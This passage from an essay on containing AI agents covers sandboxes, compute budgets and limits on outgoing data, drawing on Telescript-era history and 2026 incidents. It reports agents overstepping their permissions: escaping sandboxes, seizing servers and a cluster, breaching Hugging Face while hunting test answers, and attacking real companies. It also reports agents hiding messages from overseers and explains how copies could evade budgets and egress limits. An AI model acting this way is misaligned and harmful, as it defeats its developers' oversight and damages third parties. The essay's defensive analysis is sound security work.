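The design did well on the first two requirements for a reference monitor but less well on the third. The researchers needed a hypervisor that could run Windows and attach GPUs, so they could not use the stripped-down kind that large cloud companies prefer. They acknowledge that theirs gave an attacker more to attack. Attaching a GPU also gives a virtual machine direct access to real hardware, which cloud companies avoid for customers they don't trust. The researchers avoided that risk in the 15 main runs by leaving the GPUs out. The worm's copies sent their prompts to a shared pool of model servers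 instead, and the researchers tested installation on real GPUs separately. After the experiments, they found a small gap in the firewall. A copy with administrator rights could have sent messages from a forged address to a few services on the real machine, though it could not have received a reply.

In one run, which they left out of their results, the researchers accidentally packed a file of the test network's administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. The researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread through the network again. The outer barrier held throughout, so the mistake ruined only that run.

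### The package server at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar arrangement in July 2026, when it was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access, but when they needed to install software, they could use Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. The server had its own internet connection so that it could download packages for them (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

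The agents found two other uses for the server. It could store files, so agents in separate sandboxes began leaving each other notes there. The first note appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it was missing. They didn't need to break in to do this, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login. The server could also reach the internet, and by 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them send their own requests through it. By early July they had taken full control of the server and overloaded it.

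OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, fixed the flaw that had given the agents control, and resumed the tests two days later. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, this time by hiding them in folder names. On 9 July two agents separately gained administrator control of the virtual machine that held their containers. When the second tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it then got around them by exploiting the package server.

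The agents were looking for answers to the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents guessed that solutions might be stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run their own code on 41 of the components that process its datasets. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

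Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message channel between 7 and 13 July. His organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR, another independent group that evaluates AI models. Over the following week, agents also broke into an OpenAI computing cluster and gained administrator control of it. The cluster supported OpenAI's virtual machines and was part of the equipment meant to contain the agents.

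OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server to explore the network, but they decided they did not need to stop it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, a day after another alert.

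The Toronto researchers also placed a server between their agents and the web, but it held only material saved in advance and had no route to the internet, so an agent that took it over would have gained very little. OpenAI's server could fetch new material on request, so whoever controlled it also controlled an internet connection. In effect, the barrier included a large commercial program that OpenAI had not written and that had undiscovered flaws. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, and it is adding measures to stop a compromised program from changing those controls.

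OpenAI had described another escape the day before that announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company said it had paused an unreleased model that got out of a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### The open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic discovered the break-ins at three organisations that it reported in July after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Claude did not need to defeat a sandbox in any of the six runs involved. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the environment's internet connection open. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it generally took the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

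In four runs, the made-up company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

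The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic is rightly cautious about inferring a trend from three cases. It states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

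In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match its developers' intentions. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes them to both kinds of failure. Anthropic wrote that the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and taken harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Developers therefore can't reserve their strongest sandboxes for models they already know to be dangerous.

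In the August post, Anthropic also concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for outside testers require a sandbox with no internet access by default and a check of the configuration before each evaluation. Testers must also give the model explicit limits, worded as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about its surroundings. This requirement is sensible, but an instruction is not part of the sandbox, because it works only if the model follows it.

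Anthropic has also added a classifier that examines a model's actions during a test. If the model seems to be trying to escape, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a reference monitor, it sits between the program and the outside world. But its judgements are statistical, and nobody can prove by examining it that it will catch every attempt, so it is better suited to backing up a closed network than replacing one.

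A sandbox also gives no protection against access that its operator grants on purpose. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model an internet connection.

### The European Commission's inquiry

These incidents became an early test of the European Union's AI Act, because on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for AI developers. In September the Commission said it was looking into another OpenAI case. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports allegations that thousands of agents had ignored instructions and taken control of a German website in May. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the site, a wiki, to coordinate, according to *OpenAI's AI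 agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026).

In October, European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen announced that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

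The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing one into each company and might begin in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

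The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both companies were testing models when the break-ins happened. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to internal research. If it doesn't, the Act would barely apply to the sandboxes that hold the least-tested models, because developers mostly use those sandboxes before release.

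### How well sandboxes hold

The Anthropic incidents show what happens when someone leaves a sandbox open, but they say little about how hard it is to break out of a closed one. The published results on that point are mixed:

| Tests | What the agents were doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, 15 runs of seven days | Spreading through a test network | No copy got out |
| Anthropic's review of recent internal tests | Various evaluation tasks | No model broke through the sandbox; some took advantage of configuration mistakes, without compromising outside systems |
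| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July 2026 | Exploiting software flaws, with some tasks that may be impossible | Two agents took over the surrounding virtual machine in one day; agents reached the internet through the package server |

The first two results are weaker evidence than they look. The Toronto worm was skilled at attacking applications and operating systems, but it never showed any ability to attack a hypervisor. The models in Anthropic's review mostly had other work to do, so many may never have tried to escape. OpenAI's agents were more capable and had a strong reason to try, because they were stuck on tasks and had a very large allowance for reasoning. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

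A better measure would be to tell a strong model to escape and see whether it can. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this before an evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a way around it. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly, partly because a later change to a setting may open a gap in a secure sandbox.

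### Who controls the machine

For a developer that runs its own models, a sandbox is still among the most useful defences. It applies to every command a model gives, whatever the model's motives, and it can contain a failure that nobody predicted. It also limits copying, because the model's weights usually sit on separate servers outside the sandbox. To run elsewhere, an escaped agent would have to break into those servers too, find another model, or keep calling the original one. Anthropic's rules make the last option harder by keeping the keys to the model's service outside the sandbox, so a copied harness would have no login.

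The separation only helps if the agent can't get out of the sandbox and into the developer's other systems. OpenAI's agents did get out, and took over a cluster. Even a sound sandbox has to let some output through for the test to be useful, and that output could carry data out.

Virtual machines protect a cloud company and its other customers from a program on one customer's rented machine. They do not stop the program from using the processor time and internet connection that the customer has paid for, which may be all a replicating agent needs. On a hacked computer, the program usually runs without a sandbox, because the intruder chose where to run it.

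Once somebody has stolen a model's weights, a sandbox gives the developer no protection. A hypervisor confines a program by controlling the memory, storage and network it uses. On the thief's machine, the thief controls all of these and can read the weights, copy them and connect the model to anything. The developer could ship restrictions with the model, but the thief could remove them, just as anyone holding the Toronto worm's code could remove its launch permit.

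## Resource accounting

A program can stay inside its sandbox and still make a computer useless to everyone else by taking all the memory or processor time. A host that runs strangers' programs therefore needs resource accounting, which means measuring what each program uses and stopping it at a limit. White thought this was especially important for mobile agents because they ran unattended on servers, where a user was less likely to notice a fault than on the computer in front of them.

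In a 1998 chapter on the security of D'Agents, Gray and colleagues explain that a host needs to limit the rate of use as well as the total. An agent allowed a total of one minute of processor time might spread it over an hour without bothering anyone, or use it all at once and freeze every other program for that minute.

They also describe a problem that no single host can detect. Suppose an agent creates two child agents on other machines, each child creates two more, and so on. Every machine runs one small program that stays within its limits, but the agents together overwhelm the network. To stop this, the accounting has to cover an agent and all its descendants, wherever they go.

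### Telescript's permits

Every Telescript agent carried a permit, a record of what it could do and how many resources it could use. According to White, a permit could cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it could perform, which he calls its allowance. The unit of computation was the "teleclick", according to *Back to the Future*, an essay by General Magic veterans. A permit also granted or withheld the right to use particular instructions. *System and method for distributed computation*, General Magic's patent on the technology by White, Helgeson and Steedman, lists separate rights to travel, to create new agents and to send out clones.

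If an agent tried an instruction that its permit didn't allow, the host refused, and the agent could carry on. If it exceeded its permitted lifetime, size or allowance, the host destroyed it. To avoid being destroyed because of its own programming mistakes, an agent could set itself lower, temporary limits. Exceeding one of these produced an error that its code could handle. The shopping agent set such a limit to keep a tenth of its allowance for the journey home.

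Three parties could each impose a permit on an agent: its owner, the operator of the place it was visiting, and the operator of the surrounding region. A region was a group of machines under one management. The agent could do only what all three permits allowed. Suppose its owner allows it to use 1,000 units of computation and create new agents. The agent enters a region that allows 500 units, then a shop there that allows 200 and forbids creating agents. In the shop, it can use at most 200 units and cannot create agents. When it leaves, the next place's restrictions replace the shop's, but the agent does not regain the units it has spent.

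Under the patent's travel rules, an agent's ticket listed the resources it requested at its destination, and the destination could refuse entry if the request was too large. If an agent's lifetime ran out while it was waiting to be transferred, the host cancelled the trip. If a host could not deliver an agent, the agent went to a holding area called "purgatory", where the host could remove its rights to create agents or send clones, leaving it only the right to travel on.

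The patent also covers work that one agent does for another. In its example, an agent asks a second agent to store a message, and the host counts the work against the first agent's allowance. Without such a rule, an agent could avoid using its own allowance by getting other agents to do its work.

To control runaway families of agents, Telescript required an agent to share its allowance with the agents it created. The creator could give them only rights that it had itself.

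### Counting in Java

Few other systems had anything comparable. In an article on Aglets security, Karjoth and Lange named only Agent Tcl and Telescript as systems that controlled resource consumption. The Open Group Research Institute, an industry-backed laboratory, made such control one of the first goals of its system, Mobile Objects and Agents (MOA).

Milojicic, LaForge and Chauhan (1998), in *Mobile Objects and Agents (MOA)*, describe a negotiation before each visit by an agent to a host. The software compared the agent's requirements with the host's policy to set limits on the agent's lifetime, how many times it could move, how many communication channels it could open and how many clones it could make. The host could also cap the total number of agents present. If an agent tried to exceed a limit, the action failed and the agent received an error.

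MOA could count these things because its own software provided them. It could not cap an agent's memory, processing or network traffic, because Java had no way to do so. An agent allowed to stay for an hour could therefore use as much of the processor as it could get for the whole hour. Milojicic and colleagues could have enforced some of these limits by modifying the Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java code, but they chose to keep the standard version.

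Many Java programs could run inside one virtual machine, but the computer's operating system measured the virtual machine only as a whole. It could detect that memory was running out but not which visiting program was using it. Czajkowski and von Eicken (1998) built JRes, which recorded the memory, processor time and network use of each thread (a separate line of execution within a program) or group of threads. The host could then set limits for each. JRes measured processor time with machine-specific code and tracked memory by rewriting programs before they ran.

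Database servers that let users add their own functions also needed resource accounting. Java stopped one user's function from corrupting another's data, but not from using up the server's resources. Czajkowski, Mayr and colleagues used JRes on such servers in *Resource Control for Java Database Extensions*.

J-SEAL2, a system for mobile programs whose designers described its resource controls in 2001, relied entirely on rewriting programs to control their resource use. Before running a program, the host inserted instructions that counted the resources the program used, much as software-based fault isolation inserted instructions to check memory addresses. This worked on any standard Java virtual machine. A later version of the technique, presented by Binder of the University of Lugano, also rewrote Java's standard libraries, because a program could otherwise do much of its work in code that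 wasn't counted. The counting slowed programs down, and much of Binder's article is about reducing that slowdown.

D'Agents limited an agent's total processor time, but not the share of the processor it could take at any moment, and it did not yet limit memory. Gray and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could still tie up a machine by running a tight loop or allocating all available memory. They thought that fixing this without slowing everything down would require help from the operating system.

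### Shared budgets and fresh budgets

Telescript's rule about children strictly limits how many copies of an agent can exist. Let *B* be the original agent's budget and *c* the least that any copy must use to run. If there are *n* copies, counting the original, they use at least *nc* in total. They cannot use more than *B*, so *n* is at most *B*/*c*. With a budget of 1,000 units and a minimum use of 50 per copy, there can never be more than 20 copies, regardless of which copy made which.

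The actual number of copies is often lower because some of the budget ends up in shares too small to use. Suppose each copy spends 50 units and divides the rest equally between two children. The original passes 475 units to each child, each child passes 212.5 to each of its own, and each grandchild passes 81.25 to each of its own. The eight copies in the next generation spend 50 units each and have 31.25 each left, too little to run another copy. The total stops at 15 copies, including the original, with 250 units unspent.

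Now suppose that every copy gets a fresh budget of 1,000 units and again makes two more. The tenth generation has 1,024 copies, and the whole family has 2,047. If each copy uses 50 units, the family uses more than 100,000 in total while every copy stays well below its own limit, so even a strict cap on each copy does not stop the family from growing.

The meaning of the ceiling depends on what *c* measures. If running a copy uses 50 units a day, 1,000 units are enough to run 20 copies for one day or one copy for 20 days. If the budget renews every month, the ceiling applies to each month separately, and the family can continue indefinitely.

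The mobile agent systems handled copies in different ways:

| System | Rule for copies | Where the rule held |
|---|---|---|
| Telescript | Children share the parent's allowance | Hosts that all trust each other's counting |
| D'Agents, as built | Limits on the number of children and the number of generations | A group of machines under one management |
| D'Agents, as planned | A parent splits its electronic cash with its children | Any host that accepts the currency |
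| MOA | A limit on clones for each agent | Hosts running MOA |
| JRes | A group of threads can be counted together | One machine |

Limiting both the number of children per agent and the number of generations also keeps a family finite, but the family can still be large. With two children each and ten generations after the original, it can reach the 2,047 agents in the example above. MOA's limit on clones bounds a family only if the clones have to share what remains of that limit.

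Both Telescript and D'Agents stored the running total with the agent. In D'Agents, an agent carried a list of its limits and its usage so far, and each machine updated the list before sending the agent on. This was straightforward within one department, where the same people ran all the machines. Gray and colleagues write that when organisations did not trust each other, the receiving machine had to ignore the list, because a dishonest sender could have reduced the total or raised the limit. Telescript avoided the problem by assuming that every host was honest.

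### Paying for computing time

The Dartmouth group proposed replacing the running total with money. In *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents*, Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1998) suggested that an owner give each agent a limited amount of electronic cash to buy processor time, storage and everything else it needed. When the cash ran out, the agent would stop. The researchers expected hosts to be charitable enough to send the agent home, or at least to notify its owner.

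Each electronic bill was a short record containing the issuing bank's name, an amount, a unique number and the bank's digital signature. A host that received a bill passed it to its own bank, which sent the bill to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checked the signature, made sure nobody had already spent the bill, and recorded it as spent. The host's bank then gave the host a new bill for the same amount.

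When an agent copies itself, it also copies its bills, but each bill can be spent only once, so the agent and its copies together have no more money to spend than the original had. This shared budget holds even if the hosts distrust each other, provided they trust the banks. A host does not need to know what an agent spent elsewhere, because it can demand payment for its own services.

Owners could set prices by hand or let the agents bid. Bredin and colleagues favoured a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If three agents bid 10, 7 and 4 for a period of processor time, the first gets it for 7. An agent generally does best by bidding what the time is worth to it, since a lower bid risks losing the auction without reducing the price it would pay.

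The group also hoped that payment would give people a reason to admit strangers' agents. In *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (1999), Bredin, Kotz and Rus observe that most working systems ran only on a few cooperating sites, because a host took on risk and extra load for no benefit. They argue that with fair prices, a host would welcome even an agent that tried to use up all its resources, because the attacker would be paying for them.

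Measurement overhead and theft remained problems. Charging for every instruction would be accurate but add a lot of overhead, while a flat fee would make light users pay for heavy ones, so Bredin and colleagues looked for something in between. Theft was a risk because an agent's money was only data, which the host running the agent might be able to read. Bredin and colleagues suggested that an agent deposit small sums with a host as it ran, so that the host would gain less from one theft than from continued honest business. Gray and colleagues suggested encrypting most of the cash so that only a trusted machine could unlock it.

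The banks and resource managers were only early prototypes in 1998, and a year later the researchers still wrote that much work remained before anyone could use such a market.

### Budgets for AI agents

An AI agent that uses a company's model is easier to meter than a visiting Java program. Providers usually charge by the token, so they already count every token the model reads and writes. The agent needs the model for each step, and the provider keeps the count on its own computers, where the agent normally cannot alter it.

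Providers also set limits. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation described a monthly spending limit for each customer organisation, as well as limits on requests and tokens per minute. These applied to the organisation as a whole, so if an agent copies its harness to another computer and takes the login with it, both copies draw on the same budget. This is Telescript's rule for children, but the provider can apply it without knowing that the agent has been copied.

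The earlier calculation also works for rates. If an account allows a million tokens a minute and each copy needs at least 20,000 a minute to be useful, the account can support at most 50 copies at once. This limit no longer holds if copies can open new accounts, since each account has its own budget. This is partly why identity checks on new customers matter.

Cloud companies limit the machines a customer can rent. Amazon's default quota for its main family of GPU machines has been zero, so a new customer has to ask for permission before renting any. A quota like this enforces a limit, but a budget may not. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a budget triggers alerts but does not by itself stop spending. Spending could therefore continue overnight if nobody reads the alert until morning.

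Developers also limit agents from inside the harness. OpenAI's 2025 software kit for building agents stops a run with an error after a set number of turns, ten by default. According to Anthropic's documentation from the same year, the main agent in its programming tool Claude Code could start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, but these could not start sub-agents of their own. D'Agents could have imposed the same limit of one generation. A limit on turns is weaker if each sub-agent starts its own count from zero, because the main agent can then get more turns by delegating.

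Runaway delegation happens without any intention to replicate. In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers described building a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. The engineers added guidance to the lead agent's instructions on how many sub-agents each kind of question needed. This is a sensible way to reduce waste, but it depends on the model following the instructions. A shared token budget would have capped token use even if the model ignored the guidance.

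*Back to the Future* argues that today's AI agents are less safe than Telescript's because they have no permits. This overstates the difference in spending controls, since account limits and cloud quotas do much of what a Telescript allowance did. The essay is more convincing about how the limits work together. A Telescript permit covered travel, agent creation and computation in one record, and the software enforced it wherever the agent went. An AI agent may have a token limit with one company, a machine quota with another and a turn limit in its harness, and these limits may not take account of one another. An agent that reaches its token limit may still be able to download a public model and run it on a rented machine.

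Where a resource counter runs matters as much as where a sandbox's barrier sits. The Toronto worm's copies deleted a start-up check, and a turn limit in a harness would be just as easy to remove. No copy could have deleted a budget enforced on the model servers they shared, and that budget would have covered all of them.

Budgets can also reduce the risk of an escape. A smaller reasoning budget would probably have cut short many of the ExploitGym agents' escape attempts, but it would also have made the test a poorer measure of what the models could do. The Dartmouth design offers a compromise: an agent that runs out of cash returns home, and its owner decides whether to give it more. A person could likewise review an AI agent's actions before each budget extension, though the review achieves nothing if the system renews the budget automatically.

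### Computing time that costs the copy nothing

The main objection to resource accounting is that it works only where an honest host keeps the account. A thief who runs stolen weights on his own hardware can ignore a permit as easily as any other restriction shipped with the model. On a hacked machine, the owner pays for the electricity and nothing is charged to the copy's budget. This makes *c* zero in the formula, so even a tiny budget puts no limit on the number of copies.

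Electronic cash does not solve this problem because it cannot make a dishonest host charge, although it does protect an honest host from being cheated by an agent or by the previous host. The Dartmouth researchers worried mainly about hosts that would take too much of an agent's money, but a host that charges nothing is the greater danger with a replicating AI system.

Running copies on rented computers can cost far more than running them on stolen computing power. Suppose a data-centre GPU able to run a 27-billion-parameter model rents for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. A budget of $1,000 would support 27 copies for one day. If the copies instead break into machines with suitable GPUs, their number depends on how many such machines they can find and how quickly the owners remove them. Computing power is still scarce, so the copies may be slow or few, but nobody has set this limit or can lower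 it.

Some stolen computing time is still metered. If an intruder uses someone else's cloud account, the cloud company counts the machines and enforces the account's quota as usual. The victim gets the bill, but the quota limits both the bill and the number of copies. Copies that use a stolen login for a model provider also share the victim's spending limit, and the provider can cancel the login for all of them at once. Customers therefore have a reason to keep their limits close to what they need, even if they completely trust their own agents.

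A developer's own computers fall in between. The developer is honest and has good reason to keep count, but an agent that gains administrator control of a cluster, as OpenAI's agents did, may be able to alter the records or start unrecorded work. Keeping the records on separate machines with separate logins would make this harder.

Even accurate accounting doesn't limit a copy that can earn money. The formula treats *B* as fixed, but Bredin and colleagues wanted agents to sell services to users and to each other. Gray and colleagues saw part of this problem and required that no user be able to build up an arbitrarily large supply of currency quickly. Suppose a copy on a rented machine costs $36 a day and earns $40. It can keep running indefinitely, and after nine days it has saved enough to pay for another copy's first day. If each new copy earns as much, the copies can keep multiplying and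 paying every bill on time, unless a quota stops them from renting more machines. The cloud company's accounts would show only a growing customer.

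## Limits on outgoing data

A program that stays inside its sandbox and within its budget must still send out results to be useful. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked whether such a program could misuse its permitted outputs. His example was a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of guaranteeing this the confinement problem.

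Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. A program might store data where its owner can read it later. It might signal through something not meant for communication, such as the load it puts on the computer. Or it might encode data in a legitimate output, such as the customer's bill, which the program's owner also has to receive. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills would cut this last leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

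Lampson's full remedy, masking, was to let the customer decide everything that goes into the output. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the program could only accept or refuse the job. The operating system would have to control the unintended channels too, perhaps by slowing the program down. This could take a lot of resources, so for customers who could accept some leakage, Lampson suggested only limiting how much data those channels could carry.

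A company that sells access to an AI model has a similar problem. An intruder who takes over the servers that run the model could hide data from its confidential weights in its legitimate answers, and the company can't stop sending answers without closing its service. But it can set an egress limit, a cap on how much data leaves in a given time.

### How long a theft takes

A limit on outgoing data does little to protect a password, which is short enough to send in an instant over almost any connection. Model weights are much larger. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) noted that the weights of leading models already took up terabytes and would probably grow, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent.

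The shortest time in which a thief can move a file is

*T* = 8*S*/*R*

where *T* is the time in seconds, *S* is the file's size in bytes and *R* is the connection's speed in bits per second. The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 10 gigabits per second it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days, and at 100 kilobits per second about two and a half years.

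| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits/s | At 10 megabits/s | At 100 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 3 minutes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 27-billion-parameter model | 54 gigabytes | 43 seconds | 12 hours | 50 days |
| Harness and saved conversation | 800 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | 64 seconds |

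These figures assume that the thief uses the whole permitted rate without a break, needs every byte, and has no other way to get the data out. Ordinary traffic on the same connection would slow the theft, while compression would speed it up, and a thief may accept the resulting loss of quality. The same limit protects a company's smaller models much less.

The limit has to cover all the company's servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server could send 100 kilobits per second, together they could send a gigabit per second, and sending out the weights would take a little over two hours instead of two and a half years. Giving every server its own limit fails for the same reason as giving every copy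 of an agent a fresh budget.

A limit mainly gives people time to notice the theft. Nine days may not be enough, since OpenAI took ten days in July 2026 to connect its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. At 100 kilobits per second, stealing the model would take two and a half years, which leaves far more time. Even if nobody noticed, the model would probably be badly out of date by the time the last piece arrived.

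### How low the limit can go

The essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes the most ambitious limit. A company would cap the total data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers could still use the model normally.

A company can't set its limit on outgoing data below the total volume of its answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, an average of about 93 megabits per second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in a day. A limit of 100 kilobits per second would carry roughly 3,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, which is enough for about 60 people each reading a reply at 50 tokens per second. That might suit a small research team but not a public service. Rinberg and colleagues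 point out that a looser limit still helps, because the attacker would have to take over a large share of all outgoing traffic.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary" limits on egress (outgoing data) from the systems that hold its model weights, as part of stronger security for Claude Opus 4. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that is unusually heavy. Anthropic did not say how low the limits were, but it expected them to eventually make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. The work also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect other problems.

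Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report on these measures, calls the limits on outgoing data experimental. It presents them as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Alongside these limits, employees who needed the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission soon expired.

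### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report was an early attempt to specify how much security a model's weights need against different attackers. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
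| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions |

At SL5, a company would keep weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers. Strict rules on transfers would prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve this level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

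The experts disagreed sharply about limiting the output of systems that can read the weights. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems. A tight limit is practical for a model used by a few hundred researchers, but hardly practical for one that answers millions of customers.

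Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) side with the first group in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the main successor to RAND's top level. They hope this preliminary standard will let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They wrote it mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, so most of the models' users would be on the company's own isolated network. Inside that network, the company keeps the weights, and every system that reads them, in a "Weight Enclave". Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the rate at which data can leave, so the cap holds even if nobody detects a theft. Each company would choose its own cap, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

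The draft suggests several ways to stay under the cap. The company can remove a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or combine many results into one. It can also have the strongest model write only a research plan, which weaker models outside the enclave then carry out. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, since the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also state that the whole design assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Where that is untrue, a company needs other controls.

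The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. This first version has no measures aimed specifically at such a model, on the expectation that defences against hostile states will also address much of this threat. A cap on outgoing data supports that expectation, since it slows a transfer equally whether a spy or the model started it.

By August 2026, RAND was more optimistic about SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed only to run finished models, and concludes that companies could build them with existing technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Because the design has limited connections and fixed software, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

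### Checking the answers

A public service can't cut its outgoing traffic to almost nothing, but it can try to limit how much hidden data the traffic carries. Rinberg and colleagues, who include Keri Warr of Anthropic, propose doing this by rerunning some of the model's work.

A model chooses its tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt and seed, the model should produce almost the same answer again. The company records the prompt, seed and answer for every request, and a separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of these requests. Answers that an intruder has altered to carry data will differ from what the model should have produced.

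Honest answers also differ slightly, because computers round numbers during long calculations and small changes in the order of the steps can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. In the experiments, this affected only about 2 per cent of tokens. The checker has to accept either choice at those points, so an intruder could use those choices to send out some data.

The researchers could measure how much data an answer could hide without guessing how an intruder might hide it. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some point in an answer, that point can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data, which is zero bits for one acceptable token and one bit for two. A 500-token answer with two acceptable tokens at 2 per cent of its points and one everywhere else can therefore hide at most 10 bits. Without any check, each token could carry about 16 bits, or about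 8,000 in the whole answer.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 500 prompts from real conversations. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of what the traffic could otherwise carry, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. They report inconsistent rates for how often the checker wrongly flags a token, below 1 per cent in their summary and 0.01 per cent in their list of results.

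The check takes fairly little computation. The trusted server already has the complete answer, so it can examine all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the server will check.

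The trusted server works out what the answer should be, much as the customer in Lampson's masking worked out what the bill should be. In both cases, the untrusted program has little freedom to hide data in its output.

The bound holds only if the intruder can't control the trusted server, the records or the seeds. It also doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as the timing of replies. For self-copying AI, the most important exception is a model that leaks data through its own normal choice of words. The second run would produce the same words, so the check would not detect the leak. Such a model would first need to read its own weights, which a good sandbox prevents.

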